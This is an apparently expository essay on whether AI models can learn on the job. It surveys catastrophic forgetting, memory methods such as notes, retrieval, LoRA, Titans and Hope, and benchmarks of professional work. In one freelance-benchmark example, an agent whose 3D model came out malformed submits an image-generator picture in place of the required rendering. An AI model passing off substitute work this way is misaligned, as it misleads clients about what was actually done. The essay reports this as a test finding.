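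Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasts, distinguishes a very long memory from a solution to what he calls the "first day on the job" problem. A model with such a memory would have something like an endless context window that hardly loses quality as it fills. It could recall every earlier day at a firm and still handle the firm's odder tasks as clumsily as it did at the start. Nesov thinks that improving at those tasks would take reinforcement learning on the obscure things that a particular copy of the model deals with. He expects the long memory to come first and thinks it might add only modestly to developers' revenue. If he is right, a company could truthfully announce continual learning even though its system could do few jobs that AI couldn't do before.

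Systems also differ in how much they decide for themselves. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, defines five tiers of autonomy. On the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent keeps from its experience and when. On the second, the agent makes those decisions itself, and on the highest, it chooses its own research problems. The paper places agents such as OpenAI's Codex on the lowest tier, though they show some signs of the second.

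### Forgetting, plasticity and transfer

Developers could in principle keep training a model after release, using data from the work it does. The oldest objection is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when training on something new changes the weights that held them. Researchers described it in neural networks in 1989.

A network with two weights can show the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has already learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It now has to learn to output 3 for the input (1, 1), where it currently outputs 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network now gets the new task right, but its output for (1, 0) has changed from 1 to 2. Weights of w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have satisfied both tasks, and training that alternated between the tasks would have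 found them. If the second task had used the input (0, 1) instead, training would have changed only w₂ and left the output for (1, 0) unchanged.

Replay, a standard remedy for forgetting, alternates old and new material during training. In one theory of human memory, the hippocampus plays a similar role. It stores an experience quickly, and the cortex then learns it slowly, mixed in with others. Replay becomes unwieldy as old material accumulates, so researchers have also tried slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

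Forgetting occurs when new learning damages old learning. Loss of plasticity occurs when earlier training on many tasks makes a network worse at learning the next one. In positive transfer, learning one thing helps with another. For example, a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and the new concept may also improve her grasp of the earlier ones.

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. In his view, larger models and pretraining (the long first stage of training, mostly on text) have greatly reduced both forgetting and loss of plasticity. He notes that developers train language models in several stages with very different data, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. Experiments also show that wider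 networks forget less, partly because the changes needed for different tasks overlap less, as in the case above where training touched only w₂. Pretrained networks forget less than ones trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. Even when performance on an old task collapses, much of the information often survives inside the network, and retraining the last layers restores performance.

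Transformer, however, reports that forgetting remains as inevitable in large language models as it was in tiny ones, and that larger models may even suffer more from it. The disagreement may come partly from differences in training conditions. Developers choose the data for every training stage and can mix old material into the new. A system learning on the job would get a narrow, unselected stream of similar cases, which is much closer to the two-weight example. Lampinen claims only that the problems have shrunk.

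Lampinen considers transfer the weak point. A language model has trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet it cannot necessarily learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that training would suggest. It can often learn a new task from examples in its context window, but there is no general method for carrying what it learned beyond that window. So preventing forgetting would not by itself produce a system that learns each new program faster than the last. He adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model can reach new results in mathematics without learning the way a mathematician does.

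### Notes, retrieval and long context

*Continual Learning Exam* describes all the available methods with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the system stores outside them, e is the latest experience, and U is the procedure that updates the system. In a system with frozen weights, all learning has to go into s.

The simplest thing to store is a note that the model writes for later sessions. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, surveys variations on this approach. Chat products condense past conversations into a profile of the user. Programming agents read a file of standing instructions each time they start. Other systems keep folders of instructions, called skills, that an agent opens only when they are needed for a task. If the context window fills up during a task, the software replaces the record of hours of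 work with a summary of a few thousand tokens, a step called compaction.

Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to predict what a later copy will need. It must also identify what it learned in this session, since a new copy will already have the rest. If it predicts badly, the note may omit the reason for a decision or bring up a user's old preference where it is irrelevant.

Retrieval avoids some of this guessing. The system keeps the original documents in a database, searches them when a request arrives, and places the most relevant passages in the context window. It doesn't have to discard anything in advance, but the search has to find the right passage. This works well for a client's address, but less well for a lesson from a failed project in March that applies to a different project in July and shares no words with it.

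The third option is to keep the whole history in the context window. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the history roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons. With a training method called Context-Folding, an agent learns to do each subtask in a separate branch and bring back only a short summary, which cuts the text in active use to about a tenth.

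How long a context window lasts depends mainly on how selectively the agent takes notes. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and half must stay free for the current task. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens of permanent notes each working day would fill the other half in 250 working days, or about a year. At 10,000 tokens a day, it would fill that half in ten weeks. Moving detail into files the agent can consult would postpone the limit further, so storage is hardly an obstacle to retaining facts and preferences.

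### Small add-on weights and distillation

Other methods do change weights. The most popular, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones beside them. If a layer multiplies its input by a large table of weights W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + BA instead, where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter contains about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

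Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so no skill is permanently lost. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend recipes but could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. A firm also has to decide what to train the adapter on, and one employee's working day yields very little training data.

Context distillation tries to get round the shortage of data by using what the model can already do with information in its context window. Developers give the model useful context, such as notes or worked examples, and record the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They then train a copy to produce the same probabilities *without* the context, bringing p′(answer | question) as close as possible to p(answer | context, question), where p is the original model and p′ is the copy. Afterwards the copy behaves roughly as if the context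 were still in its window, which is now free for other text.

In a related method, the model first writes further conclusions from its experience, and developers train it on those as well. Lampinen considers distillation an effective way to move skills from context into weights, but he doubts that it could be done for every context a model is given. The copy will also reproduce any misunderstanding of the job that the model had when the notes were in its context.

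### Titans and Hope

Two designs from Google researchers go further and let part of the network change while it runs. *Titans* (2025) adds a small neural network, the long-term memory, to a model that can look directly at only a limited stretch of recent text. As the model reads, it turns each piece of text into a key k and a value v, and the memory M tries to produce v when given k. Its error is

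ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

A large error means that the text was surprising, and the memory's weights change more in response. In simplified form, the update is

S ← ηS − λ∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows, so subtracting it reduces the error. λ sets how strongly the memory reacts, η sets how long a surprise keeps affecting it, and α sets how quickly old contents fade. During its original training, the model learns to choose these numbers for each input. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning, summarises three ways of connecting the memory to the rest of the model: as additional context, as a gate on the model's attention to recent text, or as a separate layer.

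The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, according to the *Overhang* essay. After extra training on a test that scatters facts through very long documents, it answered more than 90% of questions correctly when given a million tokens of text. Outsiders have had trouble checking such results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

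Titans also does less for on-the-job learning than the phrase "learning at test time" suggests. Some of the same researchers later pointed out that what this kind of memory learns is lost when the context ends. Unless the operator saves the changed memory and reloads it, Titans is only a more compact way to remember a long session.

That remark comes from Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, which introduces the second design, Hope. They describe a standard language model as having parts that run at two extreme speeds. Attention, the mechanism that uses earlier tokens in the context window, responds to every new token, while the layers that store the model's general knowledge never change after training. Hope adds a chain of blocks that update at different intervals between these extremes, for example every 512 tokens for one block and every 2,048 for the next.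 If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still contain it, and the connections between them can help the fast block recover it.

The researchers tested this chain by adding it to existing Llama 3 models, the larger of which had 8 billion weights, and training them on another 15 billion tokens. In one set of tests, the models had to sort short texts, such as bank customers' questions, into categories while new categories kept being added. The modified models were more accurate than the same Llama models given the same extra training without the chain. They also beat two methods designed for continual learning.

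Another test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers. Models received material about a language in context, then translated phrases from it into English. The score measured each translation's character overlap with a reference translation. In the first version, the models translated from each language right after receiving its material. In the second, they received material on both languages in sequence before translating from either. The ordinary model did well in the first version, but in the second its scores fell almost to the level it reached from its original training alone. Each extra level of memory reduced the loss, and with three extra levels the modified model nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from the first version.

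This is good evidence that the chain reduces forgetting of a real skill. But it covers only two languages, while an employee has to retain hundreds of lessons over a year. It also doesn't measure transfer, meaning whether a model that had studied Manchu would need less material to learn Kalamang.

Behrouz and colleagues also trained Hope models from scratch, replacing attention with a version of Titans that modifies its own update rule. The largest had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a standard model of the same size. Hope was much worse at exact recall. On a test of finding the right line among many similar ones in 16,000 tokens of text, it succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 61% for a standard model. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention also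 scored 61%, so a practical system would probably have to keep attention.

All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The roboticist Chris Paxton, quoted in Transformer, thought Hope was far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks. He was comparing the models trained from scratch with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has an estimated trillion weights, but even the modified Llama is more than a hundred times smaller than that. Behrouz said the work might be enough for full continual learning, but he doubted it. His paper says that forgetting is "not 'solved' in general", because a network of limited size has to give something up to make room for new information.

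### The cost of separate weights for each customer

Even a method that worked perfectly would be expensive to run. A company that serves a language model keeps one set of weights and processes many customers' requests together (batching). The chips must read the weights to produce each new token, and reading them once for a hundred customers takes little longer than reading them for one.

Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes and the chips can read 10,000 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes a hundredth of a second. With a hundred customers in the batch, each pass produces one token for every customer, or 10,000 tokens a second in total. If every customer has a separate set of weights, the chips need a hundred passes to give each one a token, and output falls to 100 tokens a second. Storage for the weights rises from 100 gigabytes to 10,000. The figures are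 invented and ignore other costs, but real systems also lose output when they give up batching.

Giving each customer a small adapter avoids most of the loss. If each adapter is 1% of the size of the model, the chips read 100 gigabytes of shared weights and another 100 gigabytes of adapters, and output falls by only half. Nesov expects the first products that developers describe as continual learning to work this way, changing perhaps 1% of the weights or fewer. The full version of Hope is the hardest to serve, because almost all its weights can change during a session. Titans falls between adapters and Hope, because only its memory differs from customer to customer.

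Some firms might still find the expense worthwhile. As *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out, companies already pay more than $200,000 a year for a senior engineer, so one might well pay for a model that has absorbed its code, documents and internal messages. Requests could also still be batched if they all came from a single customer, such as a firm running hundreds of agents on one problem. A developer could instead compute one update for all users, for example to teach a model recent news, but that would not meet needs specific to one firm.

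Most commercial products offer only add-ons. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, but the customer has to prepare the data and start the training. The *Overhang* essay says that no leading model updates its weights from use, and in October 2026 Mint described released models as frozen. A narrow form of continual learning is already familiar from social media feeds, which adjust continuously to what people click on.

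Developers have reasons besides cost to keep the weights of a general assistant fixed. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could teach the model to be abusive. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that pre-release safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning.

### Tests of improvement across tasks

Most tests of AI agents score each task separately, so they do not distinguish a system that learns between tasks from one that was already good at them. Several benchmarks published in 2026 use sequences of related tasks instead. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six such sequences, in areas including programming, disease forecasting and poker. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by working through the tasks.

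In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, and it scores higher the fewer searches it needs. The database has quirks, such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, a reorganisation changes table names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The researchers ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on each question. They define the gain as

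gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The table lists some of the results and the average cost of a full run.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
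| Mem0 (automatic retrieval of memories) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE (a running playbook of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full history clearly outperformed the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 did as well as the full history. Agents often formed a mistaken belief early and kept it despite feedback. Stored lessons often made performance worse because they were out of date or generalised too far. More capable models did not always learn better. With the full history, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while its smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%.

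So these systems learn from experience, which counts against a strict version of *absence*, but they capture at most a quarter of the possible improvement. The maximum in the formula is theoretical, and a person might also fall well short of it. The sequences are only tens of tasks long, and none of the systems updated its weights. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer AI systems. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, with later assignments drawing on earlier ones. In one series, an engineer reviews known faults in a chip design, diagnoses and repairs them, and then writes the notice to customers. An agent must pass each assignment before trying the next, and passing requires meeting every item on a checklist, 27 on average. The best system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments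 and completed 23.3% of the series. Feedback and a second attempt added 5.3 percentage points for the median system.

The designers treat these scores as a sign that continual learning is still difficult, but the scores depend on both learning and general competence. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete about 24% of the series and pass about 46% of the assignments, almost exactly the best system's scores. That system may still have learned something, since the assignments get harder as a series goes on.

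*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares how agents perform on five streams of 100 subtasks when they work through the subtasks in sequence and when they do each one independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines whether an agent's earlier machine-learning research projects change where it starts a new one, what it tries and how well it finishes.

### Whether notes and context are enough

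Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that focusing on continual learning is a distraction because scaling up current systems will solve the problem. If developers keep doing so, he wrote, the result will be "indistinguishable from how humans do it". On this view, notes work poorly because models are not yet good at writing and using them. Developers could train that skill directly by having a model write notes after finishing a task, then rewarding it according to how well a new copy performs with those notes.

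Notes also have practical advantages over customised weights. A firm can read, correct and delete them, and can keep them separate from other customers' data. When a better model comes out, the firm can give it the same notes, whereas it would have to train customised weights again. New releases every few months could provide the general improvement in skill that notes cannot.

The case against starts with the limits of written notes, which Patel illustrated with his saxophone students. Much of what an experienced employee knows is tacit. She can act on it but could not write it all down, and she might not know in advance which detail will matter. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also conjectures that learning in context may only recombine concepts already in the model's weights, while changing the weights could form new ones. If so, notes could support the first two kinds of learning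 on the job indefinitely but never provide much of the third.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, doubts that the weight-based methods are close either. He told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare tidy training data for all these systems and control which parts update when. A machine that learned as a person does would collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and learn from them without overwriting earlier lessons. Liu also expects systems with several learning mechanisms to be hard to control, because nobody will know which mechanism caused a mistake.

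Liu's requirements apply to notes as much as to weights, since an agent that misreads its experience will write a bad note. The database test suggests that such misreading causes much of the present trouble. A person could write down the database's quirks on one page, yet agents kept their wrong guesses about them. Putting the lesson into the weights would not help with such failures, and a wrong belief would be harder to find there than in a text file. Better judgement about what to learn would help with either method, and could make notes good enough for many jobs before anyone solves continual learning in the weights. Patel's objection would still apply to work such as video editing, where much of the skill is hard to put into words.

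## Whether the lack of on-the-job learning is what limits AI workers today

In tests of paid work from 2025 and 2026, AI agents mostly failed for more basic reasons than a lack of on-the-job learning. They sent files that wouldn't open, left out parts of the work or produced amateurish drawings. The best agents then improved quickly without learning anything from one project to the next. For short projects, this counts against the premise of *common need*. The evidence is weaker for permanent jobs, because the tests left out most of the work where experience at a particular firm matters.

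### How to recognise a lack of learning

If a lack of learning holds an agent back, many of its failures should disappear when someone gives it the context an experienced employee has, such as past work and the manager's comments on it. Suppose an agent fails 60% of its assignments when given only a short brief and 45% when also given that context. Missing context then explains a quarter of the failures (15 out of 60). A lack of learning could explain more than that, since some of what an employee learns is hard to write down.

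The agent's work should also stay at the same standard over months of similar assignments, while a person's improves. Agents on Continual Learning Bench did improve over a series of related tasks but captured at most a quarter of the possible gain, which fits Patel's complaint. However, Asawa and colleagues designed each series so that learning a hidden pattern would improve performance, so their results can't show how many real jobs reward learning.

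A competent new hire, like the agent, starts out knowing nothing about the firm. If the new hire can do an assignment well from a written brief and the agent can't, the agent's problem is not a lack of experience at that firm. The new hire does bring skills from earlier jobs, but an AI system is supposed to get the equivalent from its training.

### Greenblatt's and Mowshowitz's replies

Greenblatt agreed with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, and he doubted that firms would automate white-collar work on a large scale without further progress. But he disagreed about the main obstacle in 2025. In his reply, which *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces, he wrote that software agents could not yet match a person who had three hours for the task. An agent that gets confused within an afternoon needs other improvements more than it needs six months of experience.

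He allowed that Patel's podcast work might be an exception. Even there, he thought simple fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the problem, and that an AI could run the training itself. He thought developers had not made this an easy feature because they could make bigger gains elsewhere.

Patel's essay had already partly answered this, since his editors had needed no specially designed practice. Greenblatt replied that the difference is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting. An AI can do the same, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. If he is right, an agent that can't see what is wrong with its work will neither fix it nor learn from it.

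Mowshowitz put more of the blame on a lack of investment. For years, many employees cost a firm more than they earn it, and a doctor in the United States needs a degree, medical school and a residency before practising alone. By comparison, Patel spent only a hundred hours working on his tools. Mowshowitz suggested that a firm could train a model for one narrow role, give it purpose-built tools and have it pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as a junior employee would.

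He also explained why few firms customise models. Suppose that customising a model costs $50,000 and saves $10,000 a month until a better model makes the customisation obsolete. If that happens after three months, the firm loses $20,000, but if it takes a year, the firm gains $70,000. So rapid progress discourages firms from customising models, and a slowdown would encourage it.

This could explain why Patel's tools remained at five out of ten, but it does not fully answer his argument. Someone has to plan and pay for the customisation Mowshowitz describes, whereas a good editor learns much of the job on her own. A large law firm could spread that cost over thousands of similar cases, but a small media business would find this harder. The need for on-the-job learning may therefore depend on the size of the employer as well as the occupation.

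### Failures on freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety's *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance work, which comes close to comparing them with new hires. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The professional who did each project supplied the brief and the client's files, so an agent started with enough information to complete it. Three evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the professional's.

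At the launch in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written comments from about 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem. A piece of work could have more than one kind. The evaluators recorded what was wrong but not why, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Problem | Share of AI work | Probable weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of simple shapes | 45.6% | Craft and perception |
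| Incomplete work, such as a video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes | 35.7% | Judgement |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% | Tool use |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% | Perception |

None of these problems comes from not knowing the client. On-the-job learning would still have helped a little, since a person who is told that a file won't open will probably check the next one. But a competent freelancer would rarely have sent an empty file in the first place.

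Many of the agents could not tell that their work was bad. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which improved the results. Other weaknesses remained. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to deliver a realistic picture of its own 3D model of a bathroom, but the model was malformed, so it submitted a picture from an image generator instead. More experience with that client would not have taught it to build the model.

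Scores have risen steeply since then. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, gives the ranking of 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Each project still comes with its own brief and files, so an agent in the test has no period of employment in which to learn.

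The best agent at launch completed 2.5% of projects and failed on the other 97.5%. The completion rate is now 41.3%, so at least 38.8% of all projects are former failures that agents now complete. Something other than on-the-job learning has therefore fixed at least 39% of the original failures.

Part of the improvement came from fairer conditions. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a budget of $30 per project at launch, and Brand and Burnham report that agents had only an hour. By July 2026, the budget was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Some of the incomplete work in the table may therefore reflect a lack of time, which makes it even weaker evidence that agents can't learn.

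The test can't show how agents would do in a job that depends on experience with particular people, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

### Office tasks with and without context

OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work closer to that of a permanent employee. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 mostly digital occupations. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work by AI models and people.

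Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI lost most often because they did not fully follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

One of those formatting errors resembles a failure to learn. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. A human assistant would have fixed this after the first complaint, but GPT-5 could not remember a complaint in its next session. The researchers therefore wrote a general instruction telling it to convert its pages to images and check them before finishing. The share of agents that did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the squares disappeared.

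GPT-5 did better across many occupations with an instruction to check its work and some improvements to its supporting software. Its main problem had therefore been failing to check its work, which has little to do with knowledge of any one firm. The instruction was only a partial fix, as serious formatting errors still affected 64% of its PowerPoint files, down from 86%.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested the effect of missing context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, chiefly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

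This supports Patel's view that context matters, but only one of the three kinds of missing detail, the manager's formatting preferences, has to be learned on the job. A capable new hire could find the data by searching the files and would know from training how to approach the problem. GPT-5's lower scores therefore reflect both a lack of local knowledge and a lack of initiative, and the lack of initiative would be a problem even on the first day of a job.

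GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, a firm's own software, or communication between people. Like the freelance test, it can reveal weaknesses other than the inability to learn on the job, but it can't show that such learning is unimportant in the work it leaves out.

#### The cost of checking

The GDPval results suggest one way in which on-the-job learning could matter more as models improve. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough:

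T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, M was under five minutes and w was 39%, so T was about 360 minutes, only 11% less than H.

If w rises to 74% and the other figures stay the same, T falls to about 219 minutes, half of which is review. Even if the model's work were always good enough, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each task. A manager spends much less time checking someone she has worked with for a year, partly because that person has learned what she wants. A model might earn the same trust through a consistently good record, without any learning, so it is uncertain how much of the checking can be removed only by on-the-job learning.

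### Newer tests of professional work

Scores on newer tests vary widely with the choice of tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a score of 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that take several hours. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, but Mercor has since revised the test, so the two figures may not be comparable. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional workflows, the best agent passes 45.9%. Its overall score is 77.4%, which suggests that it often does most of a workflow correctly but still fails.

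Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a best score of only 12% in *GDPx*. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) They designed the test to be hard for leading models and chose fields where they expect the most capable AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The score is therefore a poor guide to ordinary office work.

The most relevant result for permanent jobs comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on some of Epoch's own work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2, which led the freelance test, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

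Patel would predict this, since employees learn an organisation's standards by working there, but it would also happen if the models weren't skilled enough. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the same model with and without a large file of the organisation's past work and feedback on that work. If the file made little difference, either the model lacked general skill or it needed knowledge that documents can't convey.

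### Growing usefulness without on-the-job learning

AI models became much more useful and more widely used during 2025 and 2026, even though developers kept releasing them with frozen weights. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026.

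If a lack of on-the-job learning had been a strict limit, improvements in other abilities should have added little. One way to model a strict limit is to make a worker's usefulness equal to the lower of general skill and ability to learn the job. Once skill exceeds learning ability, more skill adds nothing. Under a formula like Kremer's, which multiplies the two, doubling skill doubles usefulness however weak the learning is. The growth in AI-written code is hard to reconcile with a strict limit in software, but it is consistent with weak learning being one factor among several.

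Later events also fit Greenblatt's explanation. He had said that software agents mainly needed to act more competently on their own, and they became more useful as they did so. However, memory tools, which partly substitute for learning, improved over the same period and may account for some of the gain.

Anthropic also released several new versions of Claude between early 2025 and May 2026, and an AI developer can use what it learns from customers to improve the next version. That would be a slow form of continual learning, carried out by the company and shared by all its customers. It could make Claude a better programmer in general, but it would not teach Claude how a particular firm works.

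The figure for code comes from Anthropic itself, and it measures code rather than jobs. An engineer who has gone from writing code to directing Claude and reviewing its work still has a job, and more code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Revenue has a similar weakness because it includes payments for tools that help people as well as for systems that replace them.

Anthropic's revenue is also still small compared with wages. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Even if all $47 billion of Anthropic's revenue had come from work in those occupations, it would equal only about 1.6% of their pay. These figures are consistent with Patel's prediction that AI would automate many tasks while most workers kept their jobs.

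### Whether software is a special case

Patel responds to the growth in AI-written code by arguing that software is unusual because its context is written down. An agent, like a new engineer, can read the existing code, comments, tests and record of past changes. Loading this material into the context window gives the agent much of what other employees learn over months at a firm. If he is right, the premise of *no workaround* fails in software but might hold in occupations where the important knowledge isn't written down.

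Software has other advantages that could explain the same growth. A programmer can run code and see at once whether it passes its tests, which helps in training a model and in correcting its work. Public code provides plenty of training material. AI developers are also programmers, so they notice weaknesses in a model's coding early and have a strong reason to fix them.

Programming was among the kinds of work on the Remote Labor Index that still often went wrong in November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen. Mazeika and colleagues had excluded back-end development, the part of software that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web viewer. The remaining projects include web games, which agents build from a brief and evaluators judge partly by how they look. Agents did well on simple interactive charts, but some of their games looked unprofessional even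 though they worked. So skill at writing code was not enough when the agent had no existing codebase to consult and no automatic test of the result. This small piece of evidence is consistent with Patel's explanation, but equally with the importance of testing.

Other occupations, such as contract law and insurance claims, could help to separate the two explanations. Their files contain much of the necessary context, but no quick test can show that a clause will hold up in court or that a settlement is fair. Rapid automation there would suggest that written context is what matters, as Patel thinks. Bookkeeping would not help, because its records are written down and its totals can be checked, so both explanations predict rapid progress.

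Sales is the opposite case. A firm can count what each salesperson sells, but much of what a good one knows about clients is never written down. If AI systems with frozen weights took over long-term client accounts and sold as much as experienced staff, on-the-job learning would be less necessary than Patel believes. If they did well in contract law but failed in sales, his explanation would look much stronger.

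The results so far are inconclusive. High scores on Mercor's law and banking tasks suggest that progress is spreading to other fields with good written records, but each task comes with its own instructions and files, and an AI grades the work against a checklist. In GDPval, the best models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while all models did poorly in some other sectors. Every GDPval task included its context in writing, so differences in how well occupations record their knowledge can't explain the gap between sectors.

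## Reliability over long tasks as the missing ability

Three months before Patel's essay, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested a different reason AI systems make poor employees. Models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. METR thought they often had the skill for each step but struggled to complete many steps in sequence. If so, small errors accumulate over a long assignment and the employer has to supervise every stage. An agent that could work for a week without a serious mistake would need far less supervision, even if it learned nothing in that time.

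### How small errors add up

If one wrong step ruins an assignment, an agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p completes the assignment with probability pⁿ, as in Kremer's formula. At 99% per step, it completes about 37% of 100-step assignments. At 99.9%, it completes about 90%.

The longest assignment it can complete at a required success rate R is

n = ln R / ln p

which is roughly ln(1/R) / (1 − p) when errors are rare. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible assignments about ten times longer.

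| Required success rate | Longest assignment at 1% error per step | At 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| 80% | 22 steps | 223 steps |
| 99% | 1 step | 10 steps |

This smooth gain leads to a sudden change when an employer has a fixed standard for reliability. Suppose a firm will stop checking 100-step assignments once 95% of them are correct, and the agent's error rate starts at 1% per step and halves every year. Its success rate rises from 37% to 61%, 78%, 88%, 94% and 97%. The firm checks every assignment until the fifth halving, then stops checking them, although the success rate has risen by only three points that year.

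The formula assumes that nobody fixes mistakes. If the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten, an error rate of 1% does no more damage than an uncorrected rate of 0.1%. Better self-checking can therefore help an agent complete longer tasks as much as making fewer mistakes does.

Checking the work in stages is an obvious workaround for low reliability. With 99% accuracy per step and one check at the end, an agent needs 273 steps on average to deliver a correct 100-step assignment, because it starts over each time the check fails. If a supervisor checks every ten steps and sends back only the failed pieces, the average falls to 111 steps. But the supervisor has to make about eleven checks, so the agent does less work but the job still requires a person.

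### How METR measures time horizons

METR tracks progress on long tasks with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them automatically. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It usually runs each agent six times per task, then fits a curve:

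success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

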